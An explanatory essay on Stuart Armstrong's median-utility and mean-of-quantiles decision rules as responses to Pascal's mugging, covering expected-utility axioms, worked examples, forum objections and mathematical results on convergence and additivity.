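# Stuart Armstrong's median-utility and mean-of-quantiles rules as answers to Pascal's mugging

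## Expected utility, Pascal's mugging and the origin of the proposal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes decision theory as dealing with preferences among outcomes and among gambles over outcomes. The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to pick the option with the highest expected utility. In September 2015 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested two replacements for that rule on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality. *Median utility rather than mean?* ranks options by their median utility. *Mean of quantiles*, posted a day later, ranks them by an average of several points spread across the range of outcomes. Armstrong wanted a rule that would agree with expected utility in ordinary life, would not require anyone to give their wallet to a stranger with an implausible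 story, and would still work for gambles that have no average.

### Expected utility and the four axioms

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Joe Carlsmith's *On expected utility* gives the example of a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving a thousand. If every life counts equally, so that utility is the number of lives saved, the certain option has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble has 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10. An expected utility maximiser therefore gambles, despite the 99% chance of saving nobody.

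Why average at all? The usual answer is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who started from an agent's preferences over gambles and put four conditions on them. Armstrong's *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009) lists them formally. In plain words:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
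- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. (A mixture gives A with some probability and C the rest of the time.)
- Independence: a preference between A and B survives when the agent mixes both, in the same proportion, with a third gamble C.

Independence is the least obvious of these. A commenter on *Median utility rather than mean?* illustrated it with a diner who orders ice cream rather than cake. The waiter then mentions a 50% chance that the kitchen has run out of both, and the diner switches to cake. The switch violates independence, because the chance of getting no dessert is the same whichever one the diner orders.

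Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a way to assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. These utilities are derived from the agent's preferences and have no meaning beyond them. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 100, then an outcome has utility 30 when the agent is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst.

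So the theorem does not require utility to be proportional to lives, days or dollars, or to be unbounded. A utility function is bounded if it has a finite upper and lower limit. The commenter AlexMennen made this point under *Mean of quantiles* with the example of an agent that wants there to be many happy people. It could value n happy people at arctan(n), which keeps rising but never reaches π/2, or about 1.57. One happy person already scores π/4, half the limit, so this agent would take one happy person for certain over a 50% chance of any finite number and a 50% chance of none. The agent satisfies every axiom but is far too cautious. Stretching the curve reduces this caution, because the curve can be nearly linear up to billions of people and flatten only beyond that.

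### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is a problem for an agent whose utility has no upper or lower limit. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the 27th power, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of threes with that many levels. 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

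The threat is almost certainly a lie, but Yudkowsky worried that the remaining probability might not be small enough to offset the stakes. Under the common formal versions of Occam's razor, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its prior probability. But 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to describe, so the stakes of a claim can grow enormously faster than its probability shrinks. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill a book as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

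Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with workable numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him tomorrow with a profit. Pascal puts the chance of the mugger keeping his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal is unpersuaded, because he thinks a repayment that large is much less likely and doubts that the man has the money. Here Pascal rightly lowers his probability as the promised sum grows.

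This time the mugger asks for a probability before he names a payoff. He says he has magic powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will also keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, or 1 util, so a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, for an expected gain of 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 utils, or 99 after subtracting the wallet. Pascal hands it over, because he has already said that his utility is unbounded, that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and that he does not believe in risk aversion or in discounting the future.

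The mugger's deal involves only finite amounts, unlike Pascal's Wager, the older argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God worthwhile however small the chance that God exists. When Pascal objects that infinite values lead to paradoxes, the mugger can truthfully answer that he never offered anything infinite.

If paying loses the agent c utils and the agent gives the promise a probability p above zero, then any payoff larger than c/p makes paying the better option. With unbounded utility there is always such a payoff, so the agent can avoid paying only if the probabilities it assigns fall at least as fast as the promised payoffs rise. With bounded utility there may not be one. If nothing could be worth more than a million utils to Pascal, then a promise he gives a probability of one in 10 quadrillion is worth at most a ten-billionth of a util, which is too little to justify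 handing over his wallet.

The first of the usual replies is that utility is bounded. The second gives lower prior probability to claims that one person can affect a huge number of others. Robin Hanson first proposed this "leverage penalty" in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, according to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, and Yudkowsky objected that it could also penalise hypotheses that deserve to be taken seriously. The third is to ignore sufficiently tiny probabilities, and Kaj Sotala's *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) sets the cutoff by how often an event is expected to happen in one lifetime. Unlike all three, Armstrong's approach keeps the agent's utilities and probabilities as they are and changes the step that combines them.

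### Medians and quantiles

A blog post from February 2013, *Median Expectation & Robust Utility* (2013), has the easiest picture of a median. Line up all the possible consequences of a choice in order of utility, give each a width equal to its probability, and see which one is in the middle. Here is a gamble with five outcomes, worst first:

| Utility | Probability | Probability of this or worse |
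|---|---|---|
| −50 | 10% | 10% |
| 0 | 25% | 35% |
| 10 | 30% | 65% |
| 20 | 25% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100% |

The quantile Q(p) is the smallest value x such that the outcome is x or worse with probability at least p. In the table, this is the outcome in the first row whose last-column entry is at least p. For p = 1/4, that entry is 35%, so Q(1/4) = 0. Similarly, Q(1/2) = 10, which is the median, and Q(3/4) = 20.

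The mean is −5 + 0 + 3 + 5 + 100 = 103, and almost all of it comes from the bottom row. If the 1,000 in that row becomes a trillion, the mean rises to about 100 billion, but the three quantiles do not change. A mugger who promises more and more changes only that row, so he cannot move the median of somebody who thinks he is probably lying. The quantiles also stay the same if the −50 becomes minus a trillion, which is a much less comfortable result.

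### How the idea developed

Armstrong had been working on this problem since 2009. That autumn he dropped the independence axiom and showed that, under mild conditions, an agent facing many independent gambles of limited spread would still end up close to expected utility. Armstrong's *In conclusion* (2009), from 23 November, then addressed the cases this result doesn't cover. The standard threat against agents that violate the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with minus the fees. Armstrong accepted this as a reason to follow expected utility in nearly all decisions. But a single meeting with Pascal's mugger offers no chance to run a money pump, and no long series of similar gambles over which luck could even out. He wrote that only someone who expects to meet the mugger 3^^^3 times has to use expected utility.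 His own preference for such extreme cases did not yet involve the median; it was to penalise options with "monstrously large standard deviations", meaning an enormous spread of outcomes, as long as those options are rare.

The 2013 blog post *Median Expectation & Robust Utility* took the median from robust statistics, where it replaces the mean because a single outlier can shift a mean by any amount. The blogger asked what would happen if decision theory did the same, and called the result "robust utility theory". One attraction was that the median gives answers where the mean does not. Suppose a pot starts at $1, triples every time a coin lands heads, and pays out at the first tails. Each further head halves the chance of getting that far but triples the prize, so the expected payout is infinite. The median payout is $1, because half of all games end on the first toss. The post also applies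 the idea to a version of Pascal's mugging and concludes that a median maximiser would refuse. The blogger was unsure how much of the existing theory would survive the change. Armstrong's two 2015 posts do not mention this one, and the idea is simple enough that several people could have had it independently.

In July 2014 Armstrong returned to the mugging with what he called unlosing agents. An unlosing agent can start with incomplete or even circular preferences, plus a rule against losing pointlessly. Suppose it prefers Oakland to San Francisco, San Jose to Oakland, and San Francisco to San Jose. If it acted on each preference in turn, it would take taxis in a circle forever. The unlosing agent notices the circle and stays put. A forward-looking version also considers the choices it expects to face later. If it expects a few thousand muggings in its life, it can refuse them all. If it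 expects 3^^^^3 independent muggings, and thinks the odds of an honest mugger are better than 1 in 3^^^^3, it pays each time.

Commenters found problems with that last part. Nobody has enough money to pay five dollars 3^^^^3 times. More seriously, the agent has to guess the probability that a mugger is honest, and if the guess is wrong for the first mugger, it is probably wrong for all the others too. The muggings are then not independent, so repeating them does not make the total more predictable, and that predictability was the reason for paying.

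In March 2015, a LessWrong user called Houshalter directly proposed using the median in a comment on the site. Houshalter complained that most answers to Pascal's mugging dealt with the thought experiment but not the real difficulty, which is that a single outlier can dominate an average. The proposed alternative was to choose whatever gives the best median outcome, the point where half of the possible outcomes are better and half are worse. Houshalter immediately saw the drawback that a median maximiser would turn down a one-dollar lottery ticket with a 20% chance of winning millions, and suggested committing in advance to a plan covering all the tickets one expects to see. This works for four or more such tickets. With three, the chance of winning nothing is 51%, so the median is still a loss, but with four it falls to 41% and the median becomes a win.

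Another user replied that utility is the thing whose expected value an agent maximises, so taking its median misuses the term. This is true of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, but the objection is weaker than it seems, because finding a median requires only the order of the outcomes, not the gaps between them. Houshalter answered with a thought experiment in which a perfectly reliable being sells tickets for extra lifetimes, each with a 1% chance of killing the buyer immediately. If the reward grows fast enough from one ticket to the next, every purchase raises expected utility, and an expected utility maximiser keeps buying until it dies. Its chance of surviving 500 tickets is below 1%.

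Questions from Kaj Sotala then prompted Armstrong to write *Median utility rather than mean?*, which appeared on 8 September 2015. Houshalter pointed out in the comments that the idea was already a few months old, and suggested a compromise between the median and the mean. Armstrong credited a comment by Houshalter with inspiring *Mean of quantiles*, which followed on 9 September.

Under the median rule, the agent chooses the option with the highest median utility, Q(1/2). A better version is to choose the policy with the highest median, where a policy is a complete plan for every situation the agent may face. Under the mean-of-quantiles rule, the agent fixes a whole number n and chooses the option with the highest average of Q(1/n), Q(2/n), ..., Q((n−1)/n).

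## The case for maximising median utility

Economists were studying rules of this kind long before Armstrong's posts. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, suggested that a rational agent might maximise a fixed quantile of its utility, such as the median, and knew of no earlier proposal. Chambers and Rostek later found axioms for quantile rules, according to *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026). Armstrong's post does not mention this work, but Manski had already proved that the median rule needs only a ranking of outcomes and always gives an answer, which are two of the properties the post relies on.

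### Rankings, muggers and missing means

Because the median depends only on the order of the outcomes, an agent can assign them any numbers that preserve that order. If g is a continuous, strictly increasing function, the median of g(u) is g applied to the median of u, so relabelling never changes which option has the highest median. An expected utility maximiser also needs to know the size of the gaps between outcomes, and to find them it has to compare gambles it may never meet. Armstrong thought people do this badly. A median maximiser only has to work out its preferences for the choices it is likely to face.

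The median rule also rejects any one-off mugging by someone who is probably lying, however much they promise. Repeated muggings can change the answer, as Armstrong wanted. If each mugger independently has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being honest, it takes about 6.9 quadrillion muggings before it is more likely than not that at least one mugger was honest. At one mugging per second, that would take about 220 million years.

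The St Petersburg game, the standard example of a gamble without a finite mean, is the tripling coin game from the previous section with a prize that doubles instead. Each of the infinitely many possible lengths of the game adds 50 cents to the mean, so the mean is still infinite. Half of all games pay $1 and the rest pay $2 or more, so any amount from $1 to $2 is a median, and Q(1/2) is the lowest of these, $1.

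The Cauchy distribution is worse for expected utility. Its graph looks like an ordinary bell curve, with the median at the centre, but its tails are so heavy that the positive and negative halves of the average are both infinite, so it has no mean.

A commenter called Irgy objected to both examples. Irgy argued that the casino's money runs out in a finite universe, so the real game has a finite mean, and that anyone who knows the world has a mean should not model it with a Cauchy distribution. But the capped game is still odd. A casino with about a trillion dollars could allow 40 tosses, which makes the mean $21, and someone who paid $21 to play would lose money 31 times out of 32.

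People's bids are closer to the median winnings than to the mean. Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, found a median bid of $1.75 among 20 students playing for real money and $1.50 among 220 people answering a hypothetical question. Raising the cap on the prize from $8 to $32,768 increased the mean winnings from $2.50 to $8.50 but barely affected the bids. People did offer more per game when they could play 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and the median winnings per game also rise with repetition. These results don't show whether people are right to bid this way.

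Armstrong's slogan for the median was that a median maximiser expects to win, while a mean maximiser wins in expectation. *Against Expected Utility*, a LessWrong post, makes a parallel case and goes further. It argues that averages matter because they win over infinitely many bets, and that for a finite number we should want the method that does best most often, which it takes to be the median rule. That is wrong, because the median rule can choose an option that usually does worse than the alternative. Suppose option A pays 10 with probability 51% and otherwise 0, while option B pays 9 with probability 51% and otherwise 20. A has the higher median, 10 against 9. If the two are independent, A beats B only when A pays 10 and B pays 9, which happens 26% of the time.

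### How far apart the median and the mean can be

Armstrong's main argument was that the median rule is usually a good substitute for expected utility. The argument starts from a bound on the distance between a policy's median and mean utility.

Let μ be the mean utility of a policy, m its median, and D its mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the outcomes from μ. Suppose m is above μ. At least half of the probability is on outcomes of m or more, and each of these is at least m − μ above the mean, so together they contribute at least (m − μ)/2 to D. The outcomes below the mean contribute as much to D as those above it, because deviations from the mean average to zero. So D is at least m − μ. When m is below μ, the same argument with the directions reversed shows that D is at least μ − m. D is also no larger than the standard deviation σ, because the average of the squared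 distances is at least the square of the average distance.

In the five-outcome gamble from the previous section, the median is 10 and the mean is 103. The gap of 93 is well below both D (about 179) and σ (about 300). Armstrong's post originally used σ. A commenter called Lumifer objected that σ can be infinite, so Armstrong switched to D, which is finite whenever the mean is.

The bound compares two summaries of the same policy. An expected utility maximiser would rather know how much it loses by picking a different policy, and that takes one more step. Let U be the policy with the highest mean and M the one with the highest median. Then

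mean(U) ≤ median(U) + D(U) ≤ median(M) + D(U) ≤ mean(M) + D(M) + D(U).

Choosing M over U lowers expected utility by at most D(U) + D(M). If both policies have a narrow spread of outcomes, the choice between the rules makes little difference. If U involves paying Pascal's mugger, D(U) is so large that the bound gives no useful guarantee.

### Many choices at once

Why should the spread be narrow? Armstrong's answer was that people make many decisions, and independent risks partly cancel out. His 2009 theorem, in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, replaces independence with two assumptions:

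- A gamble with a small enough spread is almost as good as its mean for certain. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that the agent prefers any gamble with mean μ > 0 and standard deviation below δμ to a sure (1 − ε)μ.
- The agent is not risk-loving. It never prefers a gamble with a positive mean μ to a sure μ.

If the agent is offered n independent gambles, each with a mean of at least β > 0 and a standard deviation of at most K, taking all of them gives a total with a mean of at least nβ and a standard deviation of at most K√n. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is then at most K/(β√n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Once this ratio is below δ, the agent prefers the whole collection to a sure payment of (1 − ε) times the total mean. Turning down gambles worth more than a fraction ε of that total would leave the agent with something no better than the sure payment, so it has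 to accept almost all of the expected value on offer.

A median maximiser satisfies the first assumption, by the deviation bound, but not the second. A 90% chance of 10 with a 10% chance of −50 has a mean of 4 and a median of 10, so a median maximiser prefers it to a sure 4. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly, but the inequality above still limits the loss, at least for an agent that decides in advance which gambles to take. Neither policy's deviation can exceed K√n, so the agent loses at most 2K√n. With β = 1 and K = 10, this is at most 20% of the total utility for 10,000 gambles and at most 2% for a million.

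Armstrong gave a simpler illustration in the comments on *Median utility rather than mean?*. Each deal costs q and pays 1 with probability p. Take p = 0.1 and q = 0.05, so that each deal is worth 0.05 on average. A median maximiser refuses a single deal, because it will probably lose. Offered ten, it compares the medians for each number of deals it could take:

| Deals taken | Chance of no win | Median wins | Median profit | Mean profit |
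|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 53% | 0 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 48% | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 35% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The agent takes seven of the ten deals. The last three would add to the cost without changing the median number of wins, but by declining them the agent gives up 0.15 in expected profit. With 1,000 deals on offer, it takes 997. Armstrong pointed out that the expected loss compared with a mean maximiser is less than one prize, however many deals there are.

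This works because the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians, a property that *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) lists among the drawbacks of quantile preferences. Ten deals that each have a median of −0.05 have a combined median of +0.50. A median maximiser that decided on them one at a time would refuse all ten, so Armstrong had it choose a whole policy.

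### Seat belts and house insurance

Buckling a seat belt means accepting a small, certain loss for a tiny chance of a huge benefit, just like paying the mugger. AlexMennen objected that a median maximiser treats the two choices identically when it faces either in isolation, so it cannot be refusing the mugger for the right reason. Armstrong agreed that never wearing a seat belt is a ridiculous policy, but thought the problem came from considering seat belts alone.

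Suppose that each car journey without a seat belt carries an independent 1/Ω chance of death, for some large Ω. Somebody who makes fewer than about half of Ω journeys will probably survive without a seat belt, so the median rule recommends not wearing one. But life contains many other small risks, such as crossing the road without looking or walking along the edge of a tall building. If each also has a 1/Ω chance of being fatal, and a person faces several times Ω of them, ignoring them all means almost certain death. A median maximiser will therefore take enough precautions to raise its chance of survival to just over half.

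Armstrong estimated that a median maximiser leaves itself unprotected against about 0.5Ω risks, each with a 1/Ω chance of death. He reached this figure by adding the probabilities, but independent survival chances multiply. The chance of surviving N exposures is (1 − 1/Ω)^N, or about e^(−N/Ω), which falls to one half at N = Ω ln 2, or about 0.69Ω. If Ω is a million and a life contains three million such risks, the median maximiser takes precautions against about 2.3 million of them. An expected utility maximiser takes precautions against all three million, if the burden of doing so is small enough. Their choices mostly agree, but the median maximiser has nearly a 50% chance of dying, as Armstrong acknowledged.

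His remedy was to add injuries. Suppose each unprotected exposure is 20 times as likely to injure the agent as to kill it, and the agent would accept any amount of inconvenience to avoid an injury. It now has to keep its chance of any harm below half, so it can accept only 0.033Ω exposures, and its chance of death drops to about 3%.

AlexMennen replied that this works only if the same precautions prevent both kinds of harm. If one policy has a 49% chance of death, another has a 49% chance of a light injury, and the other 51% is the same for both, their medians are equal, so a median maximiser is indifferent between them. It also wouldn't buy house insurance if losing the house would put it in the bottom half of outcomes with or without a payout, because the payout couldn't affect the median but the premium could.

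Manski noticed the general defect in 1986. Suppose one option is at least as good as another at every quantile and better at some. A quantile maximiser never strictly prefers the worse option, but it is indifferent between the two if they are equal at the quantile it maximises. Manski proposed breaking such ties by comparing further quantiles. This would settle the choice between death and a light injury, but a median maximiser still would not buy any insurance, because the premium lowers the median, so there is no tie to break.

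Armstrong answered that one-off examples are easy to construct, and that his claim concerned all of an agent's decisions together. He also suggested counting decisions that the agent only imagines facing, which would push the median closer to the mean. He saw no reason to exclude them, since people use imagined choices to work out how much they value things. AlexMennen argued that an improvement was not enough and that the decisions would have to approach a limit that is good. Armstrong admitted that it was unclear what they converge to in the real world.

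### Background uncertainty

AlexMennen also found a better defence of the median rule than Armstrong's. If an agent is already very uncertain, for other reasons, about how well its life will go, even a small probability of a large gain or loss will move the median. Facing more decisions helps the median rule mainly by creating this uncertainty. AlexMennen gave no formula, but one can be derived in a few lines.

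Let the background value have distribution F, median m and density f(m) at the median, and add an independent gain V with a small probability p. The total is x or worse with probability (1 − p)F(x) + pF(x − V), so the new median is where this equals 1/2. Call the new median m + Δ. For small p, F(m + Δ) is about 1/2 + f(m)Δ and F(m + Δ − V) is about F(m − V). Substituting these and dropping the terms in p² gives

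Δ ≈ p[1/2 − F(m − V)]/f(m).

When V is small compared with the background uncertainty, Δ is about pV, the ordinary expected value. When V is very large, F(m − V) is close to zero and Δ levels off at p/(2f(m)), which is about 1.25pσ for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Losses work the same way with the sign reversed.

So for small independent risks, the agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser with a bounded utility function. That function is the formula without the p. For a normal background with σ = 1,000 utils, it gives:

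| Actual gain V | Value the agent acts on |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8 |
| 1,000 | 856 |
| 2,000 | 1,196 |
| 1,000 quadrillion | 1,253 |

This distinguishes wearing a seat belt from paying the mugger. Suppose someone's uncertainty about the rest of their life has a standard deviation of 5,000 happy days, and death counts as a loss of 15,000. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of death raises the median by about 0.006 days, or nine minutes, which is more than enough to justify wearing a seat belt. The offer from Bostrom's mugger, which has a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of being honoured, raises it by less than a millionth of a second.

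The defence has limits. The expected loss from that one-in-a-million risk is about 22 minutes, so the agent undervalues its own life by more than half, and the error grows with the size of the loss. The agent now places some value on house insurance, but still too little if losing the house would be a disaster at least as large as the background uncertainty. The median outcome also still jumps when the chance of death passes 50%. At 49%, it is near the bottom of the outcomes in which the agent lives, about two standard deviations below the usual median, and at 51% it is death. AlexMennen added that some decisions matter only when things are already going very well or very badly, so their payoffs are not independent of the background.

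An agent following the median rule will still pay the mugger if its background uncertainty is large enough. Pascal would hand over his wallet, worth one happy day, if his background uncertainty had a standard deviation above about 8 quadrillion happy days. Nobody is that uncertain about their own life, but an agent that cares about everyone who will ever live might be. AlexMennen had also raised the possibility that the median rule may end up paying if it becomes similar enough to expected utility with unbounded utilities. Another objection is that the rule doesn't need to change, because an agent with a bounded utility function can refuse muggers while maximising expected utility. Armstrong replied that distributions with no mean remained a problem for anyone who does not bound their utility.

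### Payoffs that multiply

The argument from many choices also assumes that payoffs add together. AlexMennen objected that real decisions interact in more complicated ways. Armstrong answered that his general argument did not depend on addition, but that he didn't know whether interactions would make matters better or worse.

When each bet multiplies a player's wealth, repeating independent bets can push the mean and median much further apart. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) considers a fair coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The mean grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, but one heads and one tails together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, the mean is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the original stake, while the median is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 times. Only about 14% of players finish ahead. As *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic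 World on a Network* (2024) explains, a few players with exponentially growing fortunes dominate the average while almost everybody else is left with next to nothing.

This is a problem for Armstrong's claim that the two rules converge, but not obviously for the median rule. Most people would rather not play this game with everything they own. Gamblers who can choose their stakes often use the Kelly system, which bets the fraction of wealth that maximises its long-run growth rate. Ethier (2004) proved in *The Kelly system maximizes median fortune* that this also maximises the gambler's median fortune. Here the Kelly fraction is a quarter of current wealth, and after 100 rounds the median is about 1.9 times the original stake. The mean is about 3.5 times the stake, far below the 131 times from betting everything.

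An expected utility maximiser can bet in the same way if its utility is the logarithm of its wealth. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each all-in round adds about 0.41 or subtracts about 0.51, and the game is bad by both the mean and the median. The median maximiser makes the same choices whether utility is wealth or log wealth, because it uses only the ranking of outcomes. Repeated bets of this kind therefore bring its choices closer to maximising expected log wealth. If utility is instead proportional to wealth, or to the number of lives the money could save, they move its choices further from maximising expected utility.

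## Averaging several quantiles

Let Mₙ stand for the average that Armstrong's second rule maximises:

Mₙ = [Q(1/n) + Q(2/n) + ... + Q((n−1)/n)] / (n − 1).

With n = 2 this is the median. With n = 4 it is the average of the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. Armstrong began with this average, which he expected to keep the good features of the median and lie closer to the mean.

Averaging several quantiles fixes some of the median's defects. At n = 4 the lower quartile falls among the bad outcomes, so the agent prefers a 49% chance of a light injury to a 49% chance of death, whereas the median maximiser is indifferent. The agent also takes more precautions as n grows. In the earlier example of three million one-in-a-million risks of death, the median maximiser accepted about 690,000 of the risks. At n = 100, if precautions are little trouble, the agent tries to keep its total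 chance of death below 1%, so it accepts only about 10,000.

But the average depends on the gaps between utilities as well as their order, so it loses one of the median's attractions. For example, at n = 4, a gamble that gives 0, 4 or 9 with equal probability scores 13/3, or about 4.3, so the agent prefers it to a sure 4. If every utility is replaced by its square root, the order stays the same, but the gamble scores (0 + 2 + 3)/3, or about 1.7, and the agent prefers the sure option, now worth 2. The agent therefore needs a utility scale that fixes the gaps, and it can't simply use von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which they derived from the preferences of an expected utility maximiser.

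### From the median to the mean

Armstrong suspected that Mₙ tends to the mean as n increases, provided the mean exists. A commenter, gjm, showed why. In a plot of Q(p) against p from 0 to 1, each outcome is a strip whose width is its probability and whose height is its utility, so the area under the curve is the mean. Mₙ averages the height of the curve at evenly spaced points. Apart from a factor of n/(n − 1), this average is a Riemann sum, which approximates the area with rectangles of width 1/n.

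Riemann sums can fail when a curve runs off to infinity at one end, as Q does for an unbounded gamble, so the argument needs another step. Q never decreases. Each rectangle is therefore at least as large as the area under the curve in the interval ending at k/n, and at most as large as the area in the interval starting there. Adding these inequalities for k = 1 to n − 1 gives

∫₀^(1−1/n) Q(p) dp ≤ ((n−1)/n) Mₙ ≤ ∫_(1/n)^1 Q(p) dp.

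If the mean is finite, both integrals tend to it, and Mₙ has to follow.

It may not get there smoothly. For the five-outcome gamble from the first section, whose mean is 103:

| n | Mₙ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 4.4 |
| 11 | 103 |
| 20 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 93.9 |
| 1,000 | 102.1 |

The jump from n = 10 to n = 11 comes from the 10% chance of winning 1,000. The highest quantile in the average is Q(9/10) = 20 at n = 10 and Q(10/11) = 1,000 at n = 11. The exact match with the mean at n = 11 is a coincidence. Armstrong guessed that averaging three quantiles would come closer to the mean than using one, but here the three-quantile average, M₄, equals the median.

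### When a small chance starts to count

Suppose a gamble pays V with probability p and otherwise nothing. The quantile Q(k/n) equals V only if k/n is greater than 1 − p. Counting the values of k that qualify gives

Mₙ = V × (⌈np⌉ − 1)/(n − 1),

where ⌈np⌉ is np rounded up to a whole number. If p is 1/n or less, the weight on V is zero, and the size of the prize makes no difference. If p is any larger, the weight is at least 1/(n − 1), and a big enough prize outweighs any cost. At n = 4 the weights are:

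| Chance of the prize | Weight on the prize |
|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 0 |
| Above 25%, up to 50% | 1/3 |
| Above 50%, up to 75% | 2/3 |
| Above 75% | 1 |

A 24% chance of a prize is worth nothing to this agent, while a 26% chance is worth a third of the prize. The agent would also give up a sure 10 for a 76% chance of 11. Increasing n makes the steps in weight smaller, but when the prize is vast, even a small step changes the value by a large amount.

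Armstrong warned that an agent following this rule pays Pascal's mugger if n is large enough, and the formula gives the threshold. Bostrom's Pascal, who gave the mugger a one in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his word, refuses at every n up to 10 quadrillion, whatever the mugger promises. When n is one higher, the highest of the 10 quadrillion quantiles reaches the prize of 10¹⁸ utils, and paying is worth 99 utils, the same as in the expected utility calculation.

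For an agent that compares whole policies, repeated muggings make paying easier to justify. At n = 1,000, about 10 trillion independent muggings bring the chance of meeting an honest mugger above 0.1%. At one per second, this takes about 320,000 years, compared with 220 million years for the median rule.

Background uncertainty also makes the threshold less sharp, because an independent small chance of a gain moves every quantile slightly. The previous section's derivation for the median works for the other quantiles too. With a normal background of standard deviation σ and a tiny probability p, even an unlimited prize raises M₄ by at most about 1.5pσ and M₁₀₀₀ by at most about 3.3pσ, compared with 1.25pσ for the median. At n = 1,000, Pascal would therefore hand over his wallet if his background standard deviation were above about 3 quadrillion happy days, compared with 8 quadrillion for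 the median.

### Gambles without a mean

Armstrong also asked whether the limit of Mₙ could extend the mean to gambles that don't have one. *Decision theory without finite standard expected value* (Vallentyne and Lauwers 2014) uses a version of the St Petersburg game in which a first heads on flip k pays 2ᵏ. When n is a power of two, the highest quantile in the average is n, the next two are n/2, the next four are n/4, and so on. Each group adds up to n and there are log₂(n) groups, so Mₙ = n log₂(n)/(n − 1). This is 8/3 at n = 4, about 10 at n = 1,024 and about 20 when n is around a million. The limit is infinite, like the mean, but at any fixed n the agent pays only a modest price to play.

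The Cauchy distribution is symmetric, so Q(k/n) and Q(1 − k/n) always average to the centre, and Mₙ equals the centre for every n. Gjm compared this with the Cauchy principal value, which assigns a value to an integral that is infinite in both directions by cutting off its two ends at equal distances from zero. Armstrong noted that his own method cuts off equal probabilities instead.

Gjm suggested that the rule would be a good extension of the mean if it were additive, meaning that the value of X + Y equals the value of X plus the value of Y. Armstrong replied that this was exactly the property he wanted. Gjm suspected that the rule is not additive, and a counterexample is not hard to build.

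Let T be a random number with P(T > t) = 1/t for t ≥ 1. Take three events A, B and C that cannot happen together, each with probability 1/4 and independent of T. Define two gambles:

- X pays T on A, −T on B and 0 otherwise.
- Y pays T on A, −T on C and 0 otherwise.

Each gamble is symmetric around zero, so its Mₙ tends to 0. Their sum pays 2T on A, −T on B or C, and 0 in the remaining quarter of cases. The chance that the sum is −t or worse is 1/(2t) for t ≥ 1, so Q(p) = −1/(2p) for p up to 1/2. The chance that it exceeds t is also 1/(2t), but only for t ≥ 2, so Q(1 − p) = 1/(2p) for p below 1/4. The terms with k < n/4 cancel in pairs, which leaves

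Mₙ = −(n/(2(n−1))) × (the sum of 1/k for k from n/4 to n/2).

That sum tends to ln 2, so Mₙ for the two gambles together tends to −(1/2) ln 2, or about −0.35, even though each gamble is worth nothing separately.

For some gambles, Mₙ has no limit. Gray and Vogt (2012), in *The mean*, describe a gamble that pays 4, 16, 64 and so on with probabilities 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, and −2, −8, −32 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/32 and so on. They use it to show that the mean may not converge when the tails are cut at equal distances. Cutting equal probabilities also fails, because Mₙ tends to −4/3 along n = 3, 12, 48, ... and to −5/3 along n = 6, 24, 96, .... Armstrong had found other gambles without a limit. In all of them the extreme quantiles grew faster than any power of 1/x, where x is the probability cut off at each end, and he thought that slower growth might guarantee a limit.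 Gray and Vogt's gamble shows that it doesn't, since its extreme quantiles grow no faster than a multiple of 1/x.

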